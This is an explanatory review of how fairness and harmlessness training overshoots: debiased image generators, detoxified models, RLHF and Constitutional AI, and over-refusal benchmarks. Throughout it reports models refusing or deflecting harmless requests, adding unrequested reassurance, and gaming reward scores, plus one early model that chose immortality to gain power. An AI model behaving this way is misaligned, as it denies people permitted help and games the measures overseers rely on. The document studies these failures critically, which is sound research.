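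Fu and colleagues also tried "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". The handwritten prompts added women to these pictures, while FairImagen still produced mostly men. The researchers conclude that FairImagen adapts to the intended meaning of a prompt.

That conclusion is too generous, because FairImagen applies the same projection to every prompt without checking any facts. More likely, the association between popes and men is strong enough to survive the projection. An equally strong stereotype would survive too, whether or not it was true. The medieval blacksmith is therefore a doubtful success, since most blacksmiths were men but no rule like the Church's excluded women.

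FairImagen may also preserve male popes because its effect is weak. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on Stable Diffusion 3 and found that gender fairness rose only from 0.113 to 0.173. But they were comparing it with their own method, and their settings may not have suited it.

Chen and colleagues steer the image model itself. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in gender or race, and copied the internal activity of one layer from one run into the other. Copying had a large effect at only a few layers, so their method adds a learned push at those layers early in image generation. The method raised gender fairness to 0.597 on Stable Diffusion 3. They also tested pushes of different strengths.

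| Strength of steering | Fairness, gender | Image quality, gender | Fairness, gender and race together | Image quality, gender and race together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.467 | 0.721 | 0.414 | 0.701 |
| Default | 0.597 | 0.739 | 0.494 | 0.670 |
| High | 0.621 | 0.656 | 0.336 | 0.551 |

For gender, the change from default to high strength resembles overoptimisation, because fairness, the proxy, rises a little while quality falls a lot. When Chen and colleagues steered gender and race together, even fairness fell. This is direct evidence that too much steering harms image quality, but not that it harms historical accuracy. They tested occupations, complex scenes and everyday captions, but not popes or kings. *HoloFair* (2026) reports that its debiasing method, Fair-GRPO, improves fairness without degrading image quality, but this doesn't show whether the images are historically accurate.

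Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator could adjust the strength of the steering to protect requests where facts matter. Something would still have to recognise those requests, so steering inside the model needs the same check on context as prompt rewriting.

### Who decides what a prompt fixes?

In DivBench, Friedrich and colleagues used Wikipedia and Wikidata to help decide when to treat an attribute as fixed. An attribute is fixed if the word implies it ("actress"), if a rule requires it ("pope"), or if the record of a well-documented group contains no exceptions ("president of the United States"). For the kings of France, they retrieved the full list from Wikidata and found only men.

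These rules work better for gender than for race. DivBench has four racial categories: African, East Asian, Indian and Western. The prompts that supposedly determine race include "roman legionary", but Rome recruited in Syria and North Africa, and it isn't clear which category a Syrian would belong to. They also include "olympic medal winner", which doesn't seem to imply any particular race. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are one choice among many. DoFaiR relies on passages retrieved from Wikipedia, which may not mention a group that was present.

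When the image generator is in use, a language model decides who should appear in each picture. If Llama 3 consistently treats housekeepers as women, prompt rewriting will make every pictured housekeeper a woman. Taking a majority vote removes random errors but not a consistent bias. Users may also want something other than historical accuracy. For example, a director planning a comedy about the papacy might want a varied cast without saying so in the prompt.

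The software that scores the pictures also introduces errors. Wan and colleagues note that FairFace may respond to irrelevant features, and Friedrich and colleagues raise a similar concern about Llava's biases. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on a standard scale. These tools all sort people by how they look in a picture, which is an uncertain guide to race even for real people.

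The question of when to treat groups differently also arises for language models. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have mostly equated fairness with treating every group the same. Of the 37 language model fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded identical treatment. Yet the American military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates.

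They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for different treatment, and gave them to ten language models. One score, like recall, is the share of real differences that a model recognises. The other, like precision, falls when the model draws a distinction where none is warranted. Models that looked almost perfectly fair on older benchmarks rarely scored above 0.75 on either. More capable models were better at avoiding unwarranted distinctions, but no better at recognising real differences.

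Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it recognise fewer real differences. A model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then say that neither gender was after being given such an instruction. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences had the opposite effect and led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't. Wang and colleagues think it unlikely that any single prompt can tell a model when different treatment is appropriate. They tested text models from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that adding "except where history matters" to a standing instruction would be an unreliable fix.

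They also distinguish between questions of fact, questions of value, and requests that don't specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. A request for "a pope of the fifteenth century" is about facts. A request for "a CEO" is of the third kind, and facts alone can't settle whether the pictures should reflect today's CEOs or an ideal.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

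There is a proof that accuracy and variety conflict. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, consider questions with $k$ possible answers, of which one is correct. If a model is right in a fraction $a$ of cases, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

$$g_k(a) = -\frac{1-a}{\log k}\,\log\frac{1-a}{k-1} \;-\; \frac{a \log a}{\log k}$$

With two possible answers, a model that is right half the time can split its answers equally between them, for an evenness of 1. At 90 per cent accuracy, evenness can't exceed 0.47, and at 100 per cent it must be zero.

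The proof is sound, but it applies when the same questions measure both qualities, and a question with one right answer doesn't need evenly mixed answers. Huang and colleagues want accuracy on factual questions and even treatment on questions about individuals, and the proof doesn't rule out a model that achieves both. The conflict is unavoidable only for a system that treats both kinds of prompt alike. An image generator can avoid it by drawing only men as popes and a wide range of people as farmers.

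Experiments suggest that most of the trade-off between diversity and accuracy comes from ignoring context. Wan and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by supplying facts, and Friedrich and colleagues improved both precision and recall by checking the context. However, both results rest on small or partly circular tests.

Some of the trade-off between diversity and historical accuracy remains because the check will make mistakes. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests fix an attribute and the other 950 don't. Varying everything spoils 50 pictures, and varying nothing leaves 950 without added variety. A check that is right 90 per cent of the time in both groups spoils 5 and leaves 95 unvaried. That is far better than varying everything or nothing, but the developer still has to decide what to do when the check is unsure. Exempting more doubtful requests would protect more historical pictures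 but leave more stereotypes in place.

For open requests, the developer has to choose a target, even with better checking. The fairness scores that Fu and Chen use are highest when every group appears equally often, which would misrepresent the workforce in many occupations. A generator that matched the workforce would be accurate but would reproduce existing inequalities. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the user choose, as a translation program does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender.

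## What happens when a language model is trained for harmlessness alone?

Efforts to make language models harmless have gone wrong in a similar way. A model trained on web text picks up insults, slurs and threats. By 2021 researchers had several ways to suppress them, and they measured success with a toxicity score from software trained to recognise abusive comments. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the researchers published both what they optimised and what got worse as a result, which Google did not do for Gemini.

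### Lowering a toxicity score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested three ways to make a model of 1.4 billion parameters less toxic, separately and together. They measured toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The first method was to remove high-scoring documents from the training data, which strictly speaking comes before tuning. The second was a small version of best-of-n sampling, in which the model wrote up to four drafts and the researchers used another classifier to look for a clean one. The third steered the model's internal activity away from toxic text as it wrote.

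When the untreated model continued a non-toxic opening 25 times, the classifier flagged at least one continuation as toxic in 44 per cent of cases. With all three detoxification methods combined, this fell to 1 per cent. Human raters also found the detoxified output less toxic on average.

After strong detoxification, human raters judged that most of the continuations the classifier scored above 0.75 weren't toxic. This is to be expected, because as real toxicity gets rarer, the classifier's mistakes make up more of the high scores. Many of the mistakes involved identity. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2 per cent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might mostly have removed harmless text about gay people.

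The strictest filter kept only 22 per cent of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, rose by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and 34 per cent on the most toxic. The increase also depended on whom the text was about. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about actresses and actors, but filtering raised it more for actresses. Before filtering, loss was lower on text about Hispanic Americans than on text about European Americans, but filtering raised it more for Hispanic Americans than for any other ethnic group.

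Loss can also hide this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished drafts accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, then for a text of $n$ tokens

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le \frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

Suppose a filter lets through only one in a hundred sentences about actresses. The system would then hardly ever write about actresses, but its loss on a 100-token passage would rise by at most 0.046, from a starting value of about 3.4.

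Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that stronger detoxification does more damage to a language model. They detoxified GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and measured its perplexity on non-toxic tweets. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so higher is worse. Steering the model's internal activity multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, GeDi, has an adjustable strength. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English with GeDi switched off, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength.

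Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models wrote worse continuations of tweets in African-American English and, in particular, wandered off topic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general loss of quality probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets.

Xu and colleagues blame the gap between dialects on the labels used to train the classifiers. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also tend to target minorities, so words for those minorities appear alongside abuse more often than other words do. A classifier can therefore predict the labels fairly well by treating the dialect and the identity words as signs of abuse. Once developers steer a model by that classifier, the model avoids the dialect and those words as well as the abuse. They mention a commercial example, Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could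 discuss Christianity but not Islam.

This is better evidence of proxy failure than the record on Gemini, because more training demonstrably produced more of the fault. But neither study repeated the experiment with corrected labels, so the explanation is plausible but not fully tested.

### Why evasive answers scored well

Toxicity classifiers score wording, so they can miss a polite answer that helps someone plan a crime. Anthropic's first helpful and harmless assistant relied on people's judgements instead. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke it into bad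 behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply. The conversation then continued from the reply they chose.

Suppose a crowdworker asks how to rob a bank. If one reply lays out a plan and the other is "I can't answer that", the plan is more harmful and the refusal rightly wins. If the refusal is instead compared with a thoughtful reply that explains the risks and suggests ways to get help with debt, neither is harmful, but the longer reply gives the crowdworker more to object to. The refusal may well win again, because the crowdworker isn't asked which reply is more useful. Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker had only the weakest preference, which would have removed some of these cases but not all.

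The conversations themselves made the problem worse because each one continued from the more harmful reply, so it rarely showed a hostile request being handled well. Bai and colleagues thought this had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless, and advised other developers to have people choose the better reply. Also, 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons came from the project's first model, before any training on preferences, and none came from the later models trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore trained on little evidence about the kinds of refusals that tuning would encourage.

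Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. A reward model that does much worse than chance on helpfulness systematically scores the less helpful reply higher, so training a language model on its scores would reduce helpfulness. Reward models trained on both sets of comparisons did well on both, especially the larger ones. Anthropic used a mixture for its assistant, but the harmlessness half of the training contained no penalty for being useless.

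In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that the earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to the crowdworkers' labels, though they were less sure how much the instruction to pick the more harmful reply contributed.

Bai and colleagues also changed the instructions for new comparison tests, telling crowdworkers to choose the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of a model trained on the old data fell late in training. Yet a separate automatic score, which estimates how harmful a conversation is, kept improving. They suspect the model was becoming more evasive, which lowered its rating under the new instructions but didn't hurt its automatic score.

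### Written principles in place of labels

Constitutional AI was partly an attempt to remove this evasiveness. People still label responses for helpfulness, but a language model labels them for harmlessness, guided by 16 written principles that Anthropic calls a constitution.

The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app. Software then prompts it to criticise its answer using one of the principles and rewrite it. The new version advises against hacking because hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. After up to four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, developers train a fresh model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

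Next, the new model writes pairs of replies to red-teaming prompts. A separate feedback model receives each pair with a randomly chosen principle and a multiple-choice question about which reply is better. If it gives option A a probability of 70 per cent, the label for A is 0.7. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 such comparisons, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and then followed the ordinary RLHF process.

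Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than those trained on human labels, and the models were almost never evasive. But the rewriting stage already shows signs of overshoot. Each round raised the average harmlessness score and lowered the average helpfulness score. In one published example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first rewrite advises against theft and suggests food banks. The next critique describes this answer as perfect. The procedure has no stopping rule, so another critique follows, this time recommending stronger condemnation, and the answer gains the line "Please do not commit a crime." The last critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the conversation contains no mention of children.

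Bai and colleagues also describe "Goodharting behavior" in models over-trained with reinforcement learning. These models could be overly harsh towards users or add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to red-teaming prompts. When someone asked whether white people were superior to other races, one model firmly said no, then told the user that it was normal to wonder, that they were worthy exactly as they were, and that the model was there to listen. Some reassurance probably made some replies better, and the model learned to add it almost everywhere.

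They tried three remedies. The most direct was to rewrite some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory replies. This states the missing limit in plain words, but it works only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

Another remedy was to draw on all 16 principles instead of using one for every label. If the feedback model judges replies only by which one a friendly person would give, it may reward reassurance too heavily. Using the other principles as well dilutes that error, but it can't remove an error that all the principles share, and many of the 16 were quite similar.

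The third remedy was to make the labels less extreme. Labels that kept the feedback model's probabilities worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. However, when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually settled on one option, so its probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted the probabilities to a narrower range. A range of 20 to 80 per cent helped slightly, and 40 to 60 per cent helped more.

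The usual formula for reward models suggests why this works. To predict a preference with probability $p$, a reward model needs a gap between the two scores of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Label for the preferred reply | Gap in scores that fits it |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1.00 | Infinite |

Training with a label of 1 always pushes the two replies' scores further apart, while training with a label of 0.6 stops at a small gap. A reply that is slightly more reassuring than another then gets only slightly more reward. The limit applies to each comparison separately, so small gaps could still add up over a series of increasingly reassuring replies.

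Bai and colleagues say only that these remedies seemed to improve the replies qualitatively. They don't report how often stock phrases appeared before and after each change, so the remedies are reasonable practice, but how well they work is unmeasured.

### Training a model for the good of humanity

The closest Anthropic came to using harmlessness as the only reward was in an experiment a year later. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn good behaviour from roughly one idea, to do what is best for humanity. They expressed it in nine similar principles, one of which was to choose the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The feedback model applied these to 97,706 pairs of replies. The questions being answered were mostly about the AI itself, such as whether it wanted power or would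 resist being switched off.

The reward model trained on these labels was better in tests at recognising conventionally harmful replies than one trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though it had seen no labels for that purpose. A developer who relied on such tests would have had good reason to choose it.

Kundu and colleagues then tuned a 175-billion-parameter model against it for 500 steps. The model had already had some training in helpfulness. Performance seemed to peak around step 250. After that the model became evasive and often began its replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to". An appendix tracks its answer to the question of whether it would choose immortality or limitless power.

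| Training steps | The model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality, partly because it would leave time to gain power as well |
| 100 | Still chooses immortality, but warns that limitless power could be dangerous and that the question has no right answer |
| 250 | Won't choose, because it is a digital assistant without desires and humans should answer such questions |
| 400 | Won't choose, and recommends talking to family, friends, doctors, lawyers or counsellors |
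| 500 | Isn't designed to advise on such matters, and offers resources for counselling or mental health support |

The answer at step 100 is arguably the best, because it engages with the question and shows less desire for power than the first answer. By step 250, the supposed peak, the model has already stopped answering the question. Its later responses to the same idle question read as if the user might be in distress.

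A second example suggests that deflection peaked later. When asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school, the model at first suggested spying on people and stealing food. At step 250, it said that it had no desires of its own, but still discussed how someone might use or misuse invisibility. At step 500, it listed tasks it could do instead, such as setting reminders, and offered to find support hotlines. These two examples show how the deflection developed, but researchers would have to count refusals over a large set of prompts to learn how often it happened.

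Crowdworkers who compared models found this one progressively less helpful as training went on. They rated it as harmless as a standard Constitutional AI model at step 250, but its harmlessness rating was lower by the end. Its automatic harmfulness score, however, improved throughout training and was the best of the three models that Kundu and colleagues trained.

Goodhart's law predicts this pattern, in which one score keeps rising while people like the results less. The harmlessness rating's late fall is partly because crowdworkers were instructed to penalise evasive replies when both options were harmless, but the fall in helpfulness doesn't depend on that rule.

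Evasiveness can also make other tests uninformative. Kundu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to ask models whether they would make particular statements. The models trained for the good of humanity answered "No" to almost everything, whichever opinion the statement expressed. Their scores of about 50 per cent therefore reflected a refusal to express any preference rather than balanced views.

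### Was the missing helpfulness data to blame?

Kundu and colleagues suspect that the model became evasive mainly because its reward model had seen no comparisons about helpfulness, and they have some evidence for this. They trained another reward model on the same 97,706 comparisons plus an equal number of human comparisons about helpfulness. When they tuned a model against it, from the same starting point and with the same prompts, the model did not become evasive. It was as helpful as the standard Constitutional AI model and nearly as harmless. If they are right, the helpfulness comparisons acted as a counterweight, which is a simpler approach than the explicit constraints on harm that some later methods use.

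However, the reward model with helpfulness data also had twice as many comparisons as the other. Its good-for-humanity labels were rounded to 0 or 1 to match the human labels, while the other model kept the feedback model's probabilities. The rounding probably doesn't explain the better result, since Bai and colleagues had found that rounded labels made models worse. The extra data is a more plausible explanation.

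Helpfulness data might help for more than one reason. Half the prompts in the reinforcement learning stage were ordinary requests for assistance, but the first reward model had been trained only on questions about an AI's motives. It had to score replies about, say, a dinner menu by a standard learned from very different questions. The helpfulness comparisons gave the second reward model both a competing goal and training on ordinary requests.

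A better test would train four reward models, keep the feedback model's probabilities except where noted, and tune a model against each for well over 250 steps:

- The original good-for-humanity comparisons alone.
- The same comparisons with rounded labels.
- The original comparisons plus the human helpfulness comparisons.
- The original comparisons plus the same pairs of helpful replies, but with labels from the good-for-humanity principles.

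If Kundu and colleagues are right, only the run with human helpfulness labels should avoid becoming deflective. If the last run avoids it too, the reward model needed more varied examples rather than a second goal. Each run would need to be repeated several times, because the published result rests on one training run per reward model.

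## Do models that refuse more do less harm?

Kundu and colleagues' over-trained model got its best automatic harmlessness score while deflecting idle questions about immortality. The refusal rate has a similar weakness as a measure of safety, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers want to limit both harmful compliance, which is unsafe output in response to a harmful request, and over-refusal, which is refusal of a harmless request. If the refusal rate is a good proxy for safety, models that refuse more should at least produce harmful output less often.

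### Measuring both kinds of error

Two benchmarks made over-refusal measurable. One of them, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also has 200 harmful counterparts made with small edits, such as replacing the process with a person.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the job. One language model wrote toxic prompts and reworded them into harmless lookalikes, and three others voted on whether the results were harmless. The benchmark has 80,000 of these lookalikes, plus about 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8 per cent of the supposedly harmless prompts are toxic, so a gap of half a percentage point between two models means little.

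Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This correlation may overstate how much safety depends on over-refusal, because the study measured safety by refusals too. A model that answers a toxic prompt harmlessly, perhaps by correcting a false premise, therefore counts as unsafe. The harmless prompts also came from a hard subset of about 1,000, which the researchers chose because several leading models had refused them.

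### An audit of 21 models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) measured harmful output directly. It audited 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four benchmarks. Besides XSTest and OR-Bench, it used ToxiGen, a set of roughly 251,000 statements, half of them toxic, about 13 demographic groups, and BOLD, a set of about 7,200 harmless sentence openings from Wikipedia. The models produced over 7.1 million responses.

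Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The main results use Llama's classifications. Separating safe answers from refusals matters because a model can respond safely without refusing, which is also the idea behind OpenAI's safe-completion training. Four models show the range of results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered unsafely |
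|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are effectively independent and that no single number can summarise a model's safety.

The table supports the paper's conclusion that the refusal rate is a poor proxy for safety. Ranking models by refusals would put Airavata, an Indian model, first. Qwen-2.5-7B refused harmless prompts about one-fiftieth as often as Airavata, yet it gave unsafe answers to only about one of the 655 toxic prompts.

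Independence is a stronger claim, and it depends heavily on Airavata, which refuses harmless prompts almost four times as often as any other model. Leaving it out of the published figures changes the correlation from −0.03 to −0.40. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a single extreme value, is about −0.31 even with Airavata included. With so few models, both the −0.40 and the −0.31 could still be due to chance.

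Airavata refused most often, and the six models with the next-highest refusal rates all answered fewer than 2.5 per cent of toxic prompts unsafely. Among the eight models that refused less than 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from zero to almost 30 per cent. In this sample, models that refused often were usually safe, with Airavata a glaring exception, but a low refusal rate was almost useless for predicting safety.

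The harm figures are also much less certain than the refusal figures. The two judges' estimates of over-refusal correlate at 0.990, but their estimates of harmful compliance correlate at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.11 per cent of toxic prompts according to one judge and 1.12 per cent according to the other. Most disagreements concerned answers with disclaimers or partial help. Random errors of this kind tend to weaken the measured correlation, so the true relationship between refusal and harm may be stronger.

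One of the researchers also checked 50 cases where the judges disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The numbers can't both be right if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, because they add up to more than 50.

Most of the audited models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none is current. The audit also covers only English prompts and no proprietary models.

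### Refusals that depend on the group

Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 per cent of ToxiGen's harmless statements overall, but 16.32 per cent of those about Jewish people and 11.52 per cent of those about Latinos. In one example, the user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, without asking for anything. Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory. Xu and colleagues' detoxified models had a similar problem with identity words.

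Comparisons between groups can mislead if prompts about one group are toxic more often. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculate each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of prompts:

$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal} \mid \text{group}) = \sum_t P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{group}, t)\, P(t)$$

Here $t$ is the prompt type, either harmless or toxic, and $P(t)$ is the share of all benchmark prompts that are of that type. Suppose a model refuses 10 per cent of harmless prompts and 60 per cent of toxic ones, whichever group they concern. If 50 per cent of the prompts about one group are toxic, and 70 per cent of the prompts about another, the raw refusal rates are 35 and 45 per cent. When both groups are reweighted to 60 per cent toxic prompts, both rates become 40 per cent and the apparent bias disappears.

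On ToxiGen, the adjustment changed Llama-3-8B's rate by at most 1.16 percentage points for any group. The figures for Jewish and Latino people cover only harmless statements, so they need no adjustment.

Al Hasan and Biswas also say that models protect people with disabilities worst, but the least protected group differs from model to model, and their figures clearly support the claim only for Airavata. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 8.99 per cent of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate on prompts about mental disability, at 0.05 per cent, and its highest on prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59 per cent. Jais and Silma, two models from the Middle East, did worst on prompts about women.

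### Pushing one model harder

A correlation across models doesn't show what more safety training does to one model, because the models also differ in their data, size and developers. Röttger and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving two models a standing instruction that stresses safety and changing nothing else.

| Model | Harmless prompts fully refused | Harmful prompts fully refused |
|---|---|---|
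| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B with safety instruction | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 with safety instruction | 38.0% | 99.5% |

For Mistral-7B, the instruction's benefits outweighed its harms. Llama 2 already refused every harmful prompt at least in part, so the instruction could do little to make it safer. Adding it turned four partial refusals into full ones and made the model refuse 60 more of the 250 harmless prompts. This is overshoot, since refusals kept increasing when there was almost no benefit left to gain. Meta later dropped the instruction in response to criticism, including an early version of this study.

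Cui and colleagues also found that the trade-off between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones varied by model. An instruction to be helpful and safe made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse around 35 per cent more toxic prompts and 55 per cent more harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were around 20 and 10 per cent.

More safety training can also make models refuse more harmless prompts. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. Refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that resembled them rose together. By the end, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90 per cent of toxic prompts but refused more than 20 per cent of the harmless lookalikes. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt, such as a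 request to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10 per cent partway through training.

These results are compatible with the weak correlation across models. Suppose a model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score of harmful prompts | Threshold | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts accepted |
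|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 15.9% | 50.0% |

Lowering the threshold makes a given model safer and less helpful, as the first two rows show. But the models in the last two rows refuse harmless prompts equally often, and one accepts over twenty times as many harmful prompts because it is worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones. If safety tuning mostly lowers the threshold, it will reduce harm in any one model, but comparing refusal rates will reveal little about which of two models is safer.

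### Why harmless prompts look harmful

Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on what they call lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to a word such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. When Al Hasan and Biswas asked Llama 2 about the Python process, it declined to give instructions for harming "any living being, including a Python process". Röttger and colleagues suspect that such words appeared almost exclusively in harmful prompts in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta hasn't published it.

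In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Kim and Kim tested a related idea by rewriting the training data. A typical reply in safety data begins with a stock refusal statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and then gives a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim took 256 harmful prompts with such replies, made several versions of the replies, and fine-tuned pretrained models on each version along with 1,024 ordinary examples. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

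| Content of the safety replies | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered, AdvBench | Harmful prompts answered, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that names the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on rationales alone still refuses to help blow up a house, explaining that this is illegal and dangerous, but it will now explain how to blow up a balloon. The change seems to make models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, harmful answers rose from 2 to 6 per cent for Llama and from zero to 6 per cent for Mistral-7B. However, the rationale-only models were about as resistant as the others to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around safety training.

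Kim and Kim call the refusal statement a driver of over-refusal, but its repetition may matter more than its wording. When they replaced it with "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts. Using 15 different refusal statements raised the figure from 39 to 55 per cent. If every safety reply opens with the same words, the model can learn to produce them whenever a prompt contains a suspicious word. Producing a rationale that fits the request depends more on what the user wants. Repetition doesn't explain why a refusal statement with a rationale did worse than a statement alone.

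They also tried adding the refusal statement to replies only when the prompt contained a particular word. With "shoot" as the word, the model answered 72 per cent of harmless questions about shooting, compared with 88 per cent when no reply had the statement. Its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. The effect was less clear for "money". Answers to harmless questions about money fell from 60 to 36 per cent when the statement accompanied that word, but they also fell to 42 per cent when it accompanied any of the other four words.

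### Separating the lookalikes first

Lu and colleagues explain the problem through the way training on one prompt affects another. When a model learns to refuse a toxic prompt $x$, the change in its reply to another prompt $x'$ depends on

$$K(x', x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

where $z$ contains the model's scores for every possible first token of the reply, and $\nabla_\theta z$ describes how those scores respond to small changes in the model's parameters. If two prompts depend on the parameters in much the same way, $K$ is large, and learning to refuse one makes the model more likely to refuse the other. Lu and colleagues measured $K$ on samples of 25 prompts of each type. It was high between toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes, and stayed high throughout safety training.

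Their remedy, published in March 2026, adds a stage before ordinary safety training. They give the model toxic prompts and harmless lookalikes and adjust its earlier layers so that the two kinds produce more distinct internal activity. This is contrastive learning, which pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes different kinds apart.

With the extra stage, the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34 to 71 per cent, while its safety score fell from 95 to 94 per cent. Llama-3-8B's answer rate on the same benchmark rose from 59 to 85 per cent, and its safety score fell from 93 to 91. When Lu and colleagues instead added the lookalikes directly to the safety training data, Qwen's answer rate rose only to 53 per cent and Llama's did not change. Much of the gain therefore came from how they used the examples.

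The method lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 56 to 51 per cent, and its answers won only 46 per cent of automatically judged comparisons with those of the ordinarily trained model. The harmless lookalikes came from XSTest, so the method's high scores on that benchmark are not independent evidence.

### Shortcuts and overoptimisation

Refusing whenever the word "kill" appears is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns a simple rule that fits its training examples but isn't the one its developers wanted. Needless refusals can also have a different cause, overoptimisation, as happened when Kundu and colleagues over-trained on harmlessness.

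A developer can avoid the worst of overoptimisation by stopping training near the point where the model's actual performance peaks. A shortcut, however, can cause errors from the start of training, because it comes from a pattern in the training examples. If every prompt about killing in the safety data is harmful, a model can handle all of those prompts correctly by refusing whenever the word appears. Stopping earlier would reduce false refusals but increase harmful answers, as in Lu and colleagues' training runs.

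Kim and Kim's experiment separates the two causes well. They changed only the replies and kept the prompts and training settings the same. The share of harmless prompts that Llama failed to answer fell from 61 to 29 per cent, a drop that less optimisation can't explain.

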